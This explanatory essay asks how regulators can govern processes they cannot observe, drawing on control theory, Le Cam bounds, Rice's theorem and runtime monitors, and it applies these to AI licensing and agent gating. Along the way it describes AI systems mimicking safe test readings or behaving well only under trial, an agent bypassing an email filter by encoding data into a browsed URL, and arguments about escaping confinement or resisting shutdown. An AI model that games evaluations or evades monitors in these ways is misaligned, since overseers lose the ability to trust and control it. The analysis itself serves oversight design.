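# Can a Regulator Govern a Process It Cannot Reliably Observe?

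## What it means to govern a process you cannot see

Regulation protects people from harm by limiting what other people, firms or machines may do. Regulators seldom see everything that affects that harm. An environmental agency reads a few gauges along a river, a bank supervisor reads accounts that the bank itself prepares, and an agency that licenses artificial intelligence (AI) systems relies on test scores and incident reports. Control theorists, logicians, statisticians and economists have all asked what a regulator in this position can achieve. They use different terms, but they share a model simple enough to work through by hand, and most of their results about what a regulator cannot achieve follow the same pattern of proof.

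### State, signal, action and harm

A regulator governs a process, such as a factory, a trading program or a language model. The process's *state* is everything about it at a given moment that affects what it does next. The regulator receives only a *signal* that depends on the state, such as an inspection result, a price or a test score. It uses the signals so far to choose an *action*, which may be to allow, to forbid, to set a limit or to look again. That action and what the process itself does produce the next state, and some states cause harm.

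Let x be the state, y the signal, u the process's own choice and a the regulator's action. Each y depends on the current x, usually with some randomness. The regulator's action a is a function of all the y's so far, the next x depends on the current x, u and a, and the harm is a function of x. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, use a version of this model for machines that run on unverified software. Their regulator is a gate that either lets a proposed action through or hands control to a certified fallback, and harm is a yes-or-no property of the state. Engineers call the state *observable* when the signals are enough to work it out.

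A regulator can watch conduct (u) or its results (the harm). An inspector at a factory's discharge valve sees conduct, while one who samples the river downstream sees a result, some time later and mixed with rain and the neighbouring plant's discharge. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) formalises this difference for monitors of AI agents. Some violations appear in the monitors' readings at once. Others cannot be seen directly and show up in the state of the system only after a lag, which the paper quantifies, and by then the damage may be done. Economists call a choice that the regulator does not see *hidden action* or *moral hazard*, and much of their work on it concerns how large a fine must be when detection is unlikely.

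### Four reasons for not seeing

Noise is the mildest problem. A noisy test is informative overall but wrong in some cases, and the usual remedy is to repeat it. If a test is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three readings is right about 90% of the time. But *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* proves that when sensors share a source of error, there is a floor on detection that adding more sensors cannot remove.

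A regulator may also check a process only some of the time, while the process keeps changing. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) gives the example of a software agent that checks a passport application and records that it is ready, after which the applicant edits a required field. The record is still true of the old draft but is no evidence about the new one. Licensing has the same weakness on a larger scale. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the European Union with recognising this in its AI Act, which requires an assessment of high-risk systems before they reach the market, and incident reports and surveillance afterwards.

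Some signals merge different states. A reliable smoke alarm may sound the same for burnt toast as for a house fire. A lemma in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) states that anything an evaluator computes from what it perceives, whether a verdict, a score or an alarm, must be the same for any two situations it cannot tell apart. More data of the same kind does not help distinguish them. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) traces this loss of information to mappings that send distinct inputs to the same output, so nobody can recover the difference from the output alone.

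According to the 2026 paper *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, a supervisor who reads only a model's text cannot distinguish a model that knows the answer from one that doesn't and makes up a plausible answer, because both produce fluent, confident prose. A supervisor who can also look up the facts can often tell the two apart.

Finally, the regulated party may influence what the regulator observes, as when a firm tidies up before an inspection or an AI model adapts to its evaluation. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. Such influence is worse than ordinary noise because a test that was accurate last year may not be accurate this year, and because the errors are concentrated in the dangerous cases, where someone has a reason to produce them.

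### What blindness costs

Suppose one system in ten is unsafe. Allowing an unsafe system causes a loss of 100, forbidding a safe one causes a loss of 5, and the other outcomes cause no loss. A regulator with no signal can allow everything, for an average loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per system, or forbid everything, for an average loss of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

Now the regulator also has a test that is correct 80% of the time for both safe and unsafe systems. A regulator who follows it lets through a fifth of the unsafe systems, for an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2, and blocks a fifth of the safe ones, for an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.2 × 5 = 0.9. The total expected loss is 2.9.

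| Rule | Harm from unsafe systems | Cost of blocking safe systems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Forbid everything | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Follow the 80% test | 2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Follow the test after unsafe systems match safe ones | 8 | 0.9 | 8.9 |

In the last row, unsafe systems have learned to give the same readings as safe ones, "safe" four times in five. The readings now carry no information, so a regulator that notices this does best to go back to forbidding everything, with a loss of 4.5. If it keeps trusting the test, it loses 8.9, about twice what it would lose with no test. A blanket ban leads to a smaller loss than following the test once more than about 27% of unsafe systems have learned to give these readings.

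With costs of 100 and 5, the regulator should forbid a system whenever the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Before any test the chance is 10%, so the regulator forbids the system. A "safe" reading from the honest test lowers the chance to 2.7%, so the regulator allows it. If the test were less than about 69% accurate, a "safe" reading would leave the chance above the cutoff, and following the test would cost more than banning everything.

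So a regulator can still act when it cannot observe a process, but it will allow some harm or prohibit some systems needlessly. It should spend at most the difference between 4.5 and 2.9, or 1.6, per system on the test. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) builds an optimal policy around this kind of testing. The regulator first chooses between releasing an algorithm immediately and trying it in a sandbox, a confined setting, and then uses what it has learned to release the algorithm or withdraw it. In the model, this policy reaches the best attainable outcome for society. The policy relies on trials that reduce uncertainty, and a system that behaved well only during the trial would make the trial worthless.

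A regulator can limit harm without knowing whether a system is safe. Suppose it can also cap what any system may do, which cuts the harm from an unsafe system from 100 to 20 and imposes a loss of 1 on the users of a safe one. If the cap applies to every system, the expected loss is 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9. This equals the expected loss under the honest test, and mimicry does not change it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* gives the example of trading desks, which enforce hard limits before an order goes out. It proves that these limits are necessary because monitoring that detects and then reacts cannot stop an event that takes no time, however many monitors there are and however often they sample.

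Two well-known results can seem to contradict this. The first is the "good regulator theorem" of the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often quote as the claim that every effective regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, points out that the theorem has been proved only in limited settings. Brcic and Yampolskiy add that it concerns optimal regulators, and a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. The second result, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, is that each bit of information a controller gathers can reduce a system's entropy (roughly, its disorder) by at most one bit beyond the reduction available without that information. This allows for some control with no information at all.

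Regulating a process without observing it can keep the regulator from learning about it, a problem the one-off example leaves out. *Regulatory Fog* (Warren and Wilkening, 2010) models an agency that can force a factory to use a clean technology. The factory drifts between a good state, in which it would stay clean anyway, and a bad one, in which it would pollute. The rule keeps it clean in both states, so the agency never learns whether the rule is still needed. Suppose the factory has a 5% chance per period of switching in either direction, and a cost in the next period counts for 90% as much as the same cost now. An agency that could always see the past state would regulate permanently only if the rule cost no more than 5% of the harm it prevents. For an agency that cannot see the state while the rule is in force, Warren and Wilkening's formula puts that threshold at about 16%.

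Warren and Wilkening's historical example is the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes from 1938 until deregulation in 1978. Its rules did not cover flights within California or within Texas. Researchers found that a passenger flying from San Francisco to Los Angeles paid less than half the fare for the Boston–Washington route, a trip of similar length, with no visible loss of safety. Congress could learn from those flights how air travel worked without the Board's rules, which it could not learn from the regulated routes. Warren and Wilkening concede that direct evidence for their mechanism is hard to find, and one episode that fits it is suggestive at most.

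### The two-world argument

Most proofs that a regulator cannot do something use the same basic argument, and its simplest form comes from computer science. Two programs share a resource that only one may use at a time, and they communicate only through a single shared memory cell. Suppose the cell can hold the same value when program B is using the resource and when B does not need it. Program A has to wait in the first case and go ahead in the second. Everything A can read is identical in both cases, so it does the same thing in both, which is a mistake in one of them. Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, counted more than 100 impossibility results in that field and found that all of them rest on this idea.

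The general argument needs two possible worlds that give the regulator the same signals, however it probes them, and that have no acceptable action in common. A rule is a function from signals to actions, so any rule acts the same way in both worlds and fails in at least one. Choosing actions at random does not avoid the problem, because the odds of each action are still the same in both worlds. The probability of acting acceptably in one world plus the probability of doing so in the other is therefore at most 1.

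Real signals usually differ a little between the worlds, and the argument has a graded version for that. Let δ be the total variation distance between the signals: the largest gap, over all possible events, between the probability of the event in one world and its probability in the other. It is 0 when the signals are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Wan and colleagues consider an action that is safe in one world and unsafe in the other. Write α for the risk that the gate admits something unsafe in the bad world, and β for the chance that it refuses the safe action in the good world. Then

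α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The gate admits the action with probability at least 1 − β in the good world and at most α in the bad one. These probabilities cannot differ by more than δ, so α + β must be at least 1 − δ. The licensing example meets this bound exactly. With the honest test, α and β are both 0.2 and δ is 0.6. After the unsafe systems match the safe ones, δ is 0 and the regulator can only choose how to split a total of 1 between the two errors. If it follows the test, α is 0.8 and β is 0.2. If it bans everything, α is 0 and β is 1.

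Statisticians use a version that accounts for losses, called Le Cam's two-point method. Suppose that for every action, the loss in one world plus the loss in the other is at least Δ. *Le Cam's two-point method* (Han, 2021) shows that no rule can then keep its expected loss below (Δ/2)(1 − δ) in both worlds. In the licensing example, Δ is 5 because forbidding has a loss of 0 in the unsafe world and 5 in the safe one. With identical signals, the lower bound is therefore 2.5. The best rule can guarantee an expected loss of only about 4.8, so the bound can be loose.

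The converse is more hopeful. Alglave and Cousot prove that a guard can accept exactly the acceptable cases if, and only if, all the worlds it cannot tell apart require the same decision. A licensing agency, for example, does not need to tell one safe system from another. The result covers only the possible worlds on a list that somebody has to supply, so it offers no protection in a world missing from that list. Choosing the instruments is also hard, because finding a set of at most a given size that distinguishes every pair of worlds requiring different decisions is NP-complete. No known method does this efficiently in all cases.

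### What an impossibility theorem establishes

A two-world proof shows that a bad pair of worlds exists, but not how often it comes up. If only one system in ten million were unsafe and indistinguishable from a safe one, allowing everything would carry an expected loss of just 0.00001 per system in the example above, and the theorem would still hold. This difference between a worst-case result and a claim about typical cases is more reassuring when the regulated process is a river, which does not adjust to the gauge measuring it, than when it is a firm or program that gains from looking safe. Optimising systems of the second kind may well produce the very readings that the regulator cannot tell apart, which can make the worst case common.

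Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from their survey that impossibility results based on logical deduction rule out only 100% guarantees of safety, and that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable. That is fair for results about what a program can prove or decide, but it is less reassuring about merged signals, because the inequality above already applies to probabilities. When δ is 0, a gate that admits unsafe actions at most 1% of the time must refuse safe ones at least 99% of the time. Outside knowledge of how common each world is can help the regulator, as can an action that is tolerable in both. Wan and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem leaves open actions that are safe in either world, as well as a design that keeps the ambiguous unsafe state from ever arising. However, the regulator still cannot determine which world it is in when it makes the decision.

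The results also depend on the assumptions, sometimes on very small ones. In the memory-cell problem, Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard proved that a cell with two possible values cannot guarantee each program a turn, and they found a solution with three. Lynch recounts a later attempt, with colleagues, to prove that n programs need about n values to share a resource without shutting any program out. This seemed obvious, since with fewer values the programs could not even all record their presence, but the attempt led them to a method that needs only about half as many.

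## Results from control theory on hidden states

Control theory is the branch of engineering mathematics behind autopilots, thermostats and power grids. Its results on hidden states are most complete for *linear* systems, in which doubling the causes doubles the effects. For these systems, a short calculation shows which hidden quantities a regulator can infer from its signals and which of the rest it can safely ignore.

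### When signals reveal the state

The standard definitions come from the engineer Rudolf Kalman. Kalman, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), described a machine by its state x, a list of n numbers that changes in steps:

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B p(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

Here p is the push the regulator applies and y is the signal it receives. A, B and C are fixed tables of numbers. A describes how the machine moves on its own, B describes how a push affects it, and C describes which mixture of state variables reaches the regulator.

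The system is *observable* if a finite run of signals, together with the record of pushes, is enough to calculate the starting state exactly. We can test this by stacking C, CA, CA², …, CAⁿ⁻¹ one under another. Each row gives one equation for the n unknown numbers, and the system is observable exactly when n of these equations are independent (that is, when the stack has rank n). Kalman proved that a regulator then never needs more than n readings.

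Suppose two factories each have a leaking pond, and a single gauge downstream reads the total leakage. Each week the first leak shrinks to 90% of its size and the second to 50%. If the gauge reads 10 one week and 8.2 the next, the leaks must have started at 8 and 2, because no other split fits both readings. But if both leaks shrink to 90% each week, the gauge reads 10, then 9, then 8.1, whatever the split, so no number of readings will show how much each factory leaks. Kalman used a similar example for control, in which two identical components share one input, so nobody can steer them separately.

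The rank test is pass or fail, and a system that passes may still be hard to estimate accurately in practice. If the leaks shrink to 90% and 89% of their previous size, the system passes, but to find the first leak the regulator has to divide a small difference between readings by 0.01. An error of 0.1 in the second reading then shifts the estimate by 10, as much as the entire leakage. With 90% and 50%, the same error shifts it by only 0.25.

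Kalman showed that a controller who can steer a machine continuously may lose that ability by acting only at fixed intervals, if the interval matches the machine's own oscillation. Observing at fixed intervals can fail for the same reason. If a factory's discharge rises and falls smoothly over seven days, an inspector who comes every Monday reads the same figure each time and can't tell the discharge is changing.

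An unobservable system has modes of behaviour that cannot be determined by measuring its outputs (Gilbert, 1963). Kalman's *Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (1968) divides the state of any linear system into four parts, according to whether inputs can affect them and whether outputs reveal them. Only the part that inputs can affect and outputs reveal plays a role in how the outputs depend on the inputs. *Black-box testing*, in which a tester feeds inputs to a machine at rest and records its outputs, therefore gives information about that part alone. Another part may respond to every input without affecting any output.

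### Hidden parts that fade and hidden parts that grow

A regulator can often work without observing the whole state. For example, a leak that nobody can measure may not matter if it dries up by itself. Engineers call a system *detectable* if every part of its state that its signals don't reveal dies away by itself. According to Lehigh University's *State Space Control*, designers can often ignore the hidden part of such a system. Every observable system is detectable, as Oh notes in *Review of Linear System Theory*, and so is every stable one, even if it produces no signal.

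To *stabilise* a system is to return its state to zero, the desired condition, from any starting point. According to Texas A&M University's *State Feedback and Observers II*, a controller that uses only the measured signals can stabilise a linear system if and only if the system is detectable and every part of it that the controller cannot influence dies away by itself.

Detectability is enough because of a device called an *observer*. The regulator runs a copy of the system on a computer, applies the same pushes to it, and corrects the copy's state z whenever the real signal differs from the predicted one:

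z(t+1) = A z(t) + B p(t) + L (y(t) − C z(t))

The table L sets the size of the corrections. Subtracting the true state gives the error e = z − x, which follows

e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t).

An observer estimates a system's hidden state by running a model alongside the system and correcting it by L times the difference between the measured and predicted signals. The regulator's inputs go to both the system and the model, so they cancel out of the estimation error. If the system is observable, the designer can choose L so that the error shrinks as fast as desired. If part of the system is unobservable, an error there doesn't affect the predicted signal, so it isn't corrected and disappears only if that part decays on its own. Once the error is small, the regulator can act on the estimate as if it were the true state.

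A two-world argument shows why detectability is also necessary. Take a single hidden quantity that the regulator can push up or down but never sees:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + p(t)

(From here on, a is this growth factor, not the regulator's action.) The quantity starts at either +1 or −1. The regulator gets no signal, so it applies the same pushes in both cases, and the gap between the two runs is 2aᵗ after t steps under any policy. With a = 1.1, the gap after 20 steps is about 13.5, so at least one run is 6.7 or more from zero. With a = 0.9, if the regulator does nothing, both runs are about 0.12 from zero after 20 steps.

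Information that arrives late may be useless. Kalman noted that a controller of limited strength can recover a growing quantity only from within a bounded region. If no push can exceed 1 and a = 1.1, that region ends at a distance of 10 from zero, where the strongest push only cancels the growth of 1 per step. After 25 steps without a signal, at least one of the two runs is 10.8 from zero. The regulator could never bring that run back, even if it could observe the quantity perfectly from then on.

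The results above treat a as fixed, but some rules change it. If each case of a disease leads to 1.1 new cases, the outbreak grows, but if vaccination cuts this to 0.9, the outbreak dies out, even if nobody counts the cases. The health agency doesn't need to keep observing infections, but it does need to know roughly how much the vaccine lowers a and to check that people receive it. Doses are much easier to count than infections. A regulator that relies on such a rule must still observe compliance, and it gains only if compliance is easier to observe than the quantity itself.

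### How much information control takes

Most regulators have some signal but not a perfect one. Suppose the hidden quantity can start anywhere between −1 and 1, and the regulator receives R bits per step. After t steps it has received one of at most 2ᴿᵗ possible messages, and each message leads to one sequence of pushes. At least one message must cover starting points with a total length of 2/2ᴿᵗ or more, and growth stretches this to 2(a/2ᴿ)ᵗ. Pushing cannot narrow that spread, because a push moves all of it at once. To keep the quantity within fixed bounds, the regulator therefore needs 2ᴿ to be at least a, or

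R ≥ log₂ a bits per step.

Engineers call this the *data-rate theorem*. For a = 1.1 the minimum is about 0.14 bits per step, so one truthful yes-or-no answer every seven steps is enough, provided it identifies which half of the remaining range contains the quantity. A quantity that doubles every step needs one such answer per step. When several hidden quantities grow independently, their minimums add up. If new disturbances keep arriving, the regulator needs more than the minimum.

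These are tiny amounts of information for any real agency. The difficulty is getting information about the quantity that is growing, which even a thousand-page report may not contain.

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd's bound, mentioned earlier, leads to the same minimum. In symbols,

ΔH ≤ ΔH₀ + I,

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy that the regulator achieves, ΔH₀ is the largest reduction it could achieve without any information, and I is the number of bits it gathers about the state. Growth at a = 1.1 adds 0.14 bits of entropy per step, and pushes alone remove none, so the regulator must gather at least 0.14 bits per step just to keep the spread from widening. A rule that lowers a to 0.9 takes effect through ΔH₀ instead. It removes about 0.15 bits per step with no information at all.

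The cybernetician Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety* says that a regulator's range of responses limits how much it can reduce the variety of outcomes. Suppose that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. If there are 12 kinds of disturbance and the regulator has 3 responses, each outcome can result from at most 3 kinds of disturbance, so the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 4. Measured in bits, the entropy of the outcomes is at least the entropy of the disturbances minus the entropy of the responses. Brcic and Yampolskiy list the law as proved for perfect information and infinite speed, so a real regulator may do worse than this limit.

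That first supposition matters a lot. An off switch leads to the same outcome whatever the disturbance, so one response can deal with all 12. The law is therefore a much less serious constraint on a regulator that is allowed to stop a process than on one that has to keep it running well.

Ashby also saw that a regulator that acts only on errors cannot respond until an error has occurred. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow. When a cow's blood cools, its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. Normally, though, nerves in the skin sense cold air and trigger this response before the blood temperature drops at all. An agency that relies on incident reports has no such early warning. It must let some incidents happen in order to learn anything, and the more incidents it prevents, the fewer it has to learn from.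 In a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, Ashby says that a regulator that held the error at exactly zero would cut itself off from the information that made its success possible.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem is much narrower than the title of their paper suggests. In its setting, a system takes one of several states at random, with fixed probabilities. The regulator sees the state and picks a response, possibly at random, and the state and response together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes picks a response that leads to outcome 1 and sometimes one that leads to outcome 2. If in that state it always picked the response that leads to whichever of the two outcomes is more likely overall, the entropy would fall,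 because a likely outcome would become likelier at the expense of a less likely one. The original regulator was therefore not optimal.

An optimal regulator can randomise only between responses that lead to the same outcome. If it drops this pointless randomness, it has exactly one response for each state of the system. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model of the system because its responses are a function of the system's states. They acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models in this sense, and describe these as unnecessarily complex.

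Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objects that this is not what anyone usually means by a model. A regulator that copies the state to its output would qualify. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) points out that a regulator that gives the same response in every state would also qualify, so one that always presses a machine's off switch can be a "model" of that machine. Low entropy is also a strange measure of success. The same explanation borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F, which would count as successful by this measure.

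The more important objection for a regulator with poor signals is that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's state perfectly, so the theorem can't show what happens when it can't.

In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator observes a signal instead of the state and must maximise expected utility, the average value of the outcomes. The best regulator, again without pointless variation, then responds the same way to any two signals that give the same probabilities for the hidden states. If two different inspection reports both leave a 2.7% chance that a system is unsafe, they lead to the same decision. The regulator behaves as if it calculated these probabilities and based its response only on them, though it need not contain anything that does the calculation.

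Wentworth left open whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. That case is harder because the best response to one signal can depend on the responses to all the others, but the result still holds. Randomising between two responses produces a mixture of two outcome distributions, and the entropy of a mixture is never below the average entropy of its parts. The regulator can therefore always do at least as well by choosing one of the two responses.

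A second repair shows when a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives information in two rounds and has to decide what to remember from the first before it sees the second. It must act optimally while storing as little as possible. The second round can also change what is at stake, in enough ways that any difference in the probabilities of the hidden states will matter to some possible decision. Wentworth proves that under these conditions the regulator's memory must be equivalent to the full set of those probabilities.

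In the licensing example, with costs fixed at 100 and 5, the agency has to remember only whether the probability that a system is unsafe is above 1 in 21. If a legislature could later change the costs to any values, probabilities of 2.7% and 2.8% might call for different decisions, so the agency would have to remember the exact probability.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, prove a version of the good regulator theorem that covers robots and animals with limited senses. In their model, an agent and its environment each have a state, and they affect each other in steps, with no randomness. An observer decides which combinations of the two states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of good combinations that the pair never leaves once inside.

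The observer can use such a set to attribute beliefs to the agent. When the agent is in a given state, the observer treats it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that the set pairs with the agent's state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently with what the agent senses. The observer can therefore interpret every good regulator as having a model, although this interpretation is the observer's own and may be of no use.

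Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice that the designer of a regulator should always begin by building a model. They give a doorstop as an example of a regulator whose own model is useless. It has a single state, so its one "belief", that the door is somewhere in the range where the doorstop will hold it, never changes. A detective who rules out suspects one clue at a time is at the other extreme. A cap on what every AI system may do, as in the licensing example, is closer to the doorstop than to the detective. A doorstop's designer has to know enough about doors to make it heavy enough, but the doorstop works without that knowledge.

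### How AI writers use these results

Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* cites control theory as evidence that humans cannot fully control advanced AI. Yampolskiy takes Ashby to have shown that successful control requires a model of the thing controlled, and argues that people cannot model a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Ashby's theorem doesn't support this argument. It covers only regulators that can fully observe the system, and the "model" it requires can be as crude as an off switch. A locked cell will hold a chess champion even if the guard could never predict the champion's moves. It will hold an escape artist only if the builder thought of all the ways out. This is the better version of Yampolskiy's worry, but it concerns design and doesn't follow from the theorem.

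Yampolskiy makes a similar argument from requisite variety. A superintelligence would face a nearly unlimited range of situations and would need a nearly unlimited range of responses to be safe in all of them, so restricting its responses would remove variety it needs to be safe. This argument assumes that no single response, such as stopping, is safe in many situations. The law of requisite variety also can't be used to determine whether a shutdown command would still work on a system that resists it, because that depends on the system.

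Yampolskiy also offers a logical proof. An AI under *explicit control* carries out every order literally. If it is given the order "Disobey!", obeying means disobeying, and disobeying means failing to follow the order, so no AI can follow every possible order. Brcic and Yampolskiy later classed this as a proof "under degenerate conditions". They note that it covers only explicit control and applies equally to humans, even to a person's control over themselves. Armies still function, though their soldiers could not follow that order either. *On Controllability of AI* allows that people could give up some of an AI's capability in return for some control, and that such a system might be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. The paper disputes that complete control with complete safety is possible, and its evidence is more persuasive on that point than against partial control.

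The survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy makes the more technical claim that controlling a system's state is impossible without observability, because uncontrollability is the dual of unobservability. That doesn't follow from the duality. Kalman proved that a system is controllable if and only if its *dual* is observable, and the dual is a different system, constructed by flipping the table A across its diagonal, exchanging inputs and outputs, and reversing time.

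The hidden quantity from earlier shows that a system can be controllable without being observable. It is controllable in Kalman's sense because, from any starting value x, a push of −ax brings it to zero in one step. It is not observable because it sends no signal. Its dual is a quantity that the regulator can read but not push, so it is observable but not controllable, as the duality theorem requires. In the 1968 lectures, Kalman said that nobody yet knew whether the duality principle held as a theorem outside linear systems.

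Brcic and Yampolskiy may have had a more practical point in mind. A system is "controllable" if a suitable push exists for every state, but a regulator that doesn't know the state can't tell which push to use. Control fails if the hidden quantity grows, but not knowing it does no lasting harm if it fades. The accurate requirement is therefore detectability, which means that any quantity the regulator can't infer from its observations must fade on its own.

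*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, a 2025 post on AI testing, treats an evaluation as a regulator meant to produce "pass" when an AI model has a certain property and "fail" otherwise. Tests have moved from simple sums to repairing software, so an evaluation must now contain at least a partial model of a computer system. The post argues that an honesty test would need a partial model of the AI itself, including how the AI stores beliefs and turns them into actions. A reader replied that the theorem is irrelevant to this problem and that hidden properties are hard to measure in every science. The reader recommended measuring simple things and validating the measurements thoroughly, for instance by changing the prompt and the setting and checking whether the result holds.

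The reader is right about the original theorem, which would require the evaluator to see the property directly. Wentworth's second repair gives the post's argument more support. Evaluators often collect evidence before anyone knows which decisions it will inform, and recording only a pass mark may discard something that a later decision needs. But the repair concerns what to do with evidence, and doesn't ensure that the evidence distinguishes an honest AI from a dishonest one. Some evaluations also don't need a model of the AI. An evaluator can find out whether a piece of software works by running it, regardless of who or what wrote it.

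### Known dynamics and a process that does not fight back

These results all assume that someone already knows how the process behaves. Kalman's observer contains an exact copy of the table A. If a regulator believes that a hidden quantity is shrinking (a = 0.9) when it is actually growing (a = 1.1), it will leave the quantity alone, and with no signal it will never discover the mistake. Conant and Ashby assume that the probabilities of the system's states are constant or change only slowly.

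The theory also leaves out any choice by the process itself. Conant and Ashby call the system the regulator's "opponent", but it is an opponent that draws its moves from fixed probabilities whatever the regulator does. Kalman's equations likewise have no term for the process's own choice, u. With that term added, the state follows

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B p(t) + u(t)

and the observer's error becomes

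e(t+1) = (A − LC) e(t) − u(t).

A process can drive its state away from the regulator's estimate. If it acts only on hidden parts of the state, the signals the regulator observes never change.

This undermines even detectability. A hidden leak that shrinks to 90% of its size each week is harmless if left alone. If the factory's owner secretly adds 1 to it every week, it climbs towards 10 and stays near that level. Engineers can allow for such interference by designing for the worst u up to a given size, but that requires knowing the most the owner can add.

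## Results from logic on which rules a monitor can enforce

Control theory deals with regulators that see too little of a process, but logicians have found limits that apply even to a regulator that sees everything, including the full code of the program it regulates. The best known is *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property concerns what programs do, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Never emailing customer records is one such property.

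### Why no algorithm can check every program

Let Q be any program that cannot send email. A second program can run Q to the end and then email the customer records. This second program breaks the rule against emailing those records exactly when Q finishes, so an algorithm that could check every program against the rule could also tell whether Q finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

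The regulator has no method that can always determine from a program's code whether the program complies. This differs from the difficulty in a two-world argument, because a program that complies and one that doesn't have different code, and the regulator can read both.

*The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions such as changing a database or calling a web service. The paper treats compliance with a policy as a property of a program's effects on the world. The theorem then implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its effects comply, unless the policy allows everything or forbids everything.

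The theorem still allows checkers that are right about most of the programs people write and return "don't know" for the rest. It also assumes that programs have unlimited memory. A machine with a fixed memory has finitely many states, so an algorithm can in principle check them all, though there may be far too many to check in practice. For example, an agent with 10 tools and 100 possible settings for each has 1,000 possible actions at every step, which makes 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of 20 actions.

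### Enforcing a rule without deciding about every program

A regulator can refuse any program that nobody has proved safe. If the proofs are correct, it never admits an unsafe program, but it will refuse some safe ones. For the rule about customer records, any proof system the regulator accepts will leave some safe programs without a proof. If every safe program had one, an algorithm could run a program on every input in turn while searching for a proof that it is safe, and it would eventually find either a violation or a proof. The algorithm would then decide whether any given program is safe, which Rice proved no algorithm can do.

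Another option is to restrict what programs can express. A program without loops always finishes, so a checker can follow it to the end. McCann gives the example of Rego, a language for writing access policies, whose designers left out loops for this reason. However, programmers then can't write everything they might want to.

McCann favours a gate. The program may run any computation, but it cannot send an email or change a database itself. It has to submit a request, and the gate checks whether the program has permission for it. Operating systems handle requests to open files in much the same way. Rice's theorem does not apply because the gate examines only the short, structured request, not the program that sent it.

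The "two boundaries" of McCann's title are the limits of what a system can do and the limits of what its rules cover. Actions the system can take without any rule covering them are a risk, while rules about actions it cannot take are "theater". In McCann's example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, and a filter checks its emails for sensitive information. The agent puts sensitive data into a web address and opens it in the browser, which the filter doesn't monitor. A gate that handles every request would at least receive this one.

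The gate might still let the request through, because if the policy allows the agent to browse and the data is encoded, the request looks like any other visit to a web page. To stop it, the gate would have to limit the agent to approved addresses, or block browsing once the agent has read sensitive data. McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems about the architecture, which establish that no effect bypasses the gate, but concedes that the gate will enforce a bad policy as reliably as a good one.

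McCann is affiliated with Mashin, Inc., which develops this kind of architecture, so the paper's case against the alternatives should be read with some caution. For example, McCann calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, the chance that at least one action in 100 escapes it is 63%. This assumes that each action has an independent 1% chance of escaping. The assumption fails if the agent repeats one covered action 100 times, since none of them escapes, or if it looks for a gap in coverage, since it may then need only one attempt.

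### What a monitor can enforce from a single run

A gate that remembers earlier requests can enforce more rules than one that judges each request alone. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out a limit on what such memory can achieve. His monitor watches the steps of one run of a program and stops it just before a step that would break the rule. The monitor doesn't use the program's code or any information about what the program might have done in other circumstances.

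Schneider proved that this kind of monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at some definite step, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything before the first read and blocks every message after it.

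"Everyone who asks for access eventually gets it" is not a safety property. However long someone has waited, access may still come at the next step, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Adding a deadline makes it one, because the rule is violated once the deadline passes without access being granted.

A monitor may be unable to enforce a deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. If a rule says that the system must deliver within three time units of a request, the monitor can't enforce it, because it can neither stop the clock nor make the delivery. It can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block logins. Roughly, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an action it can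 block.

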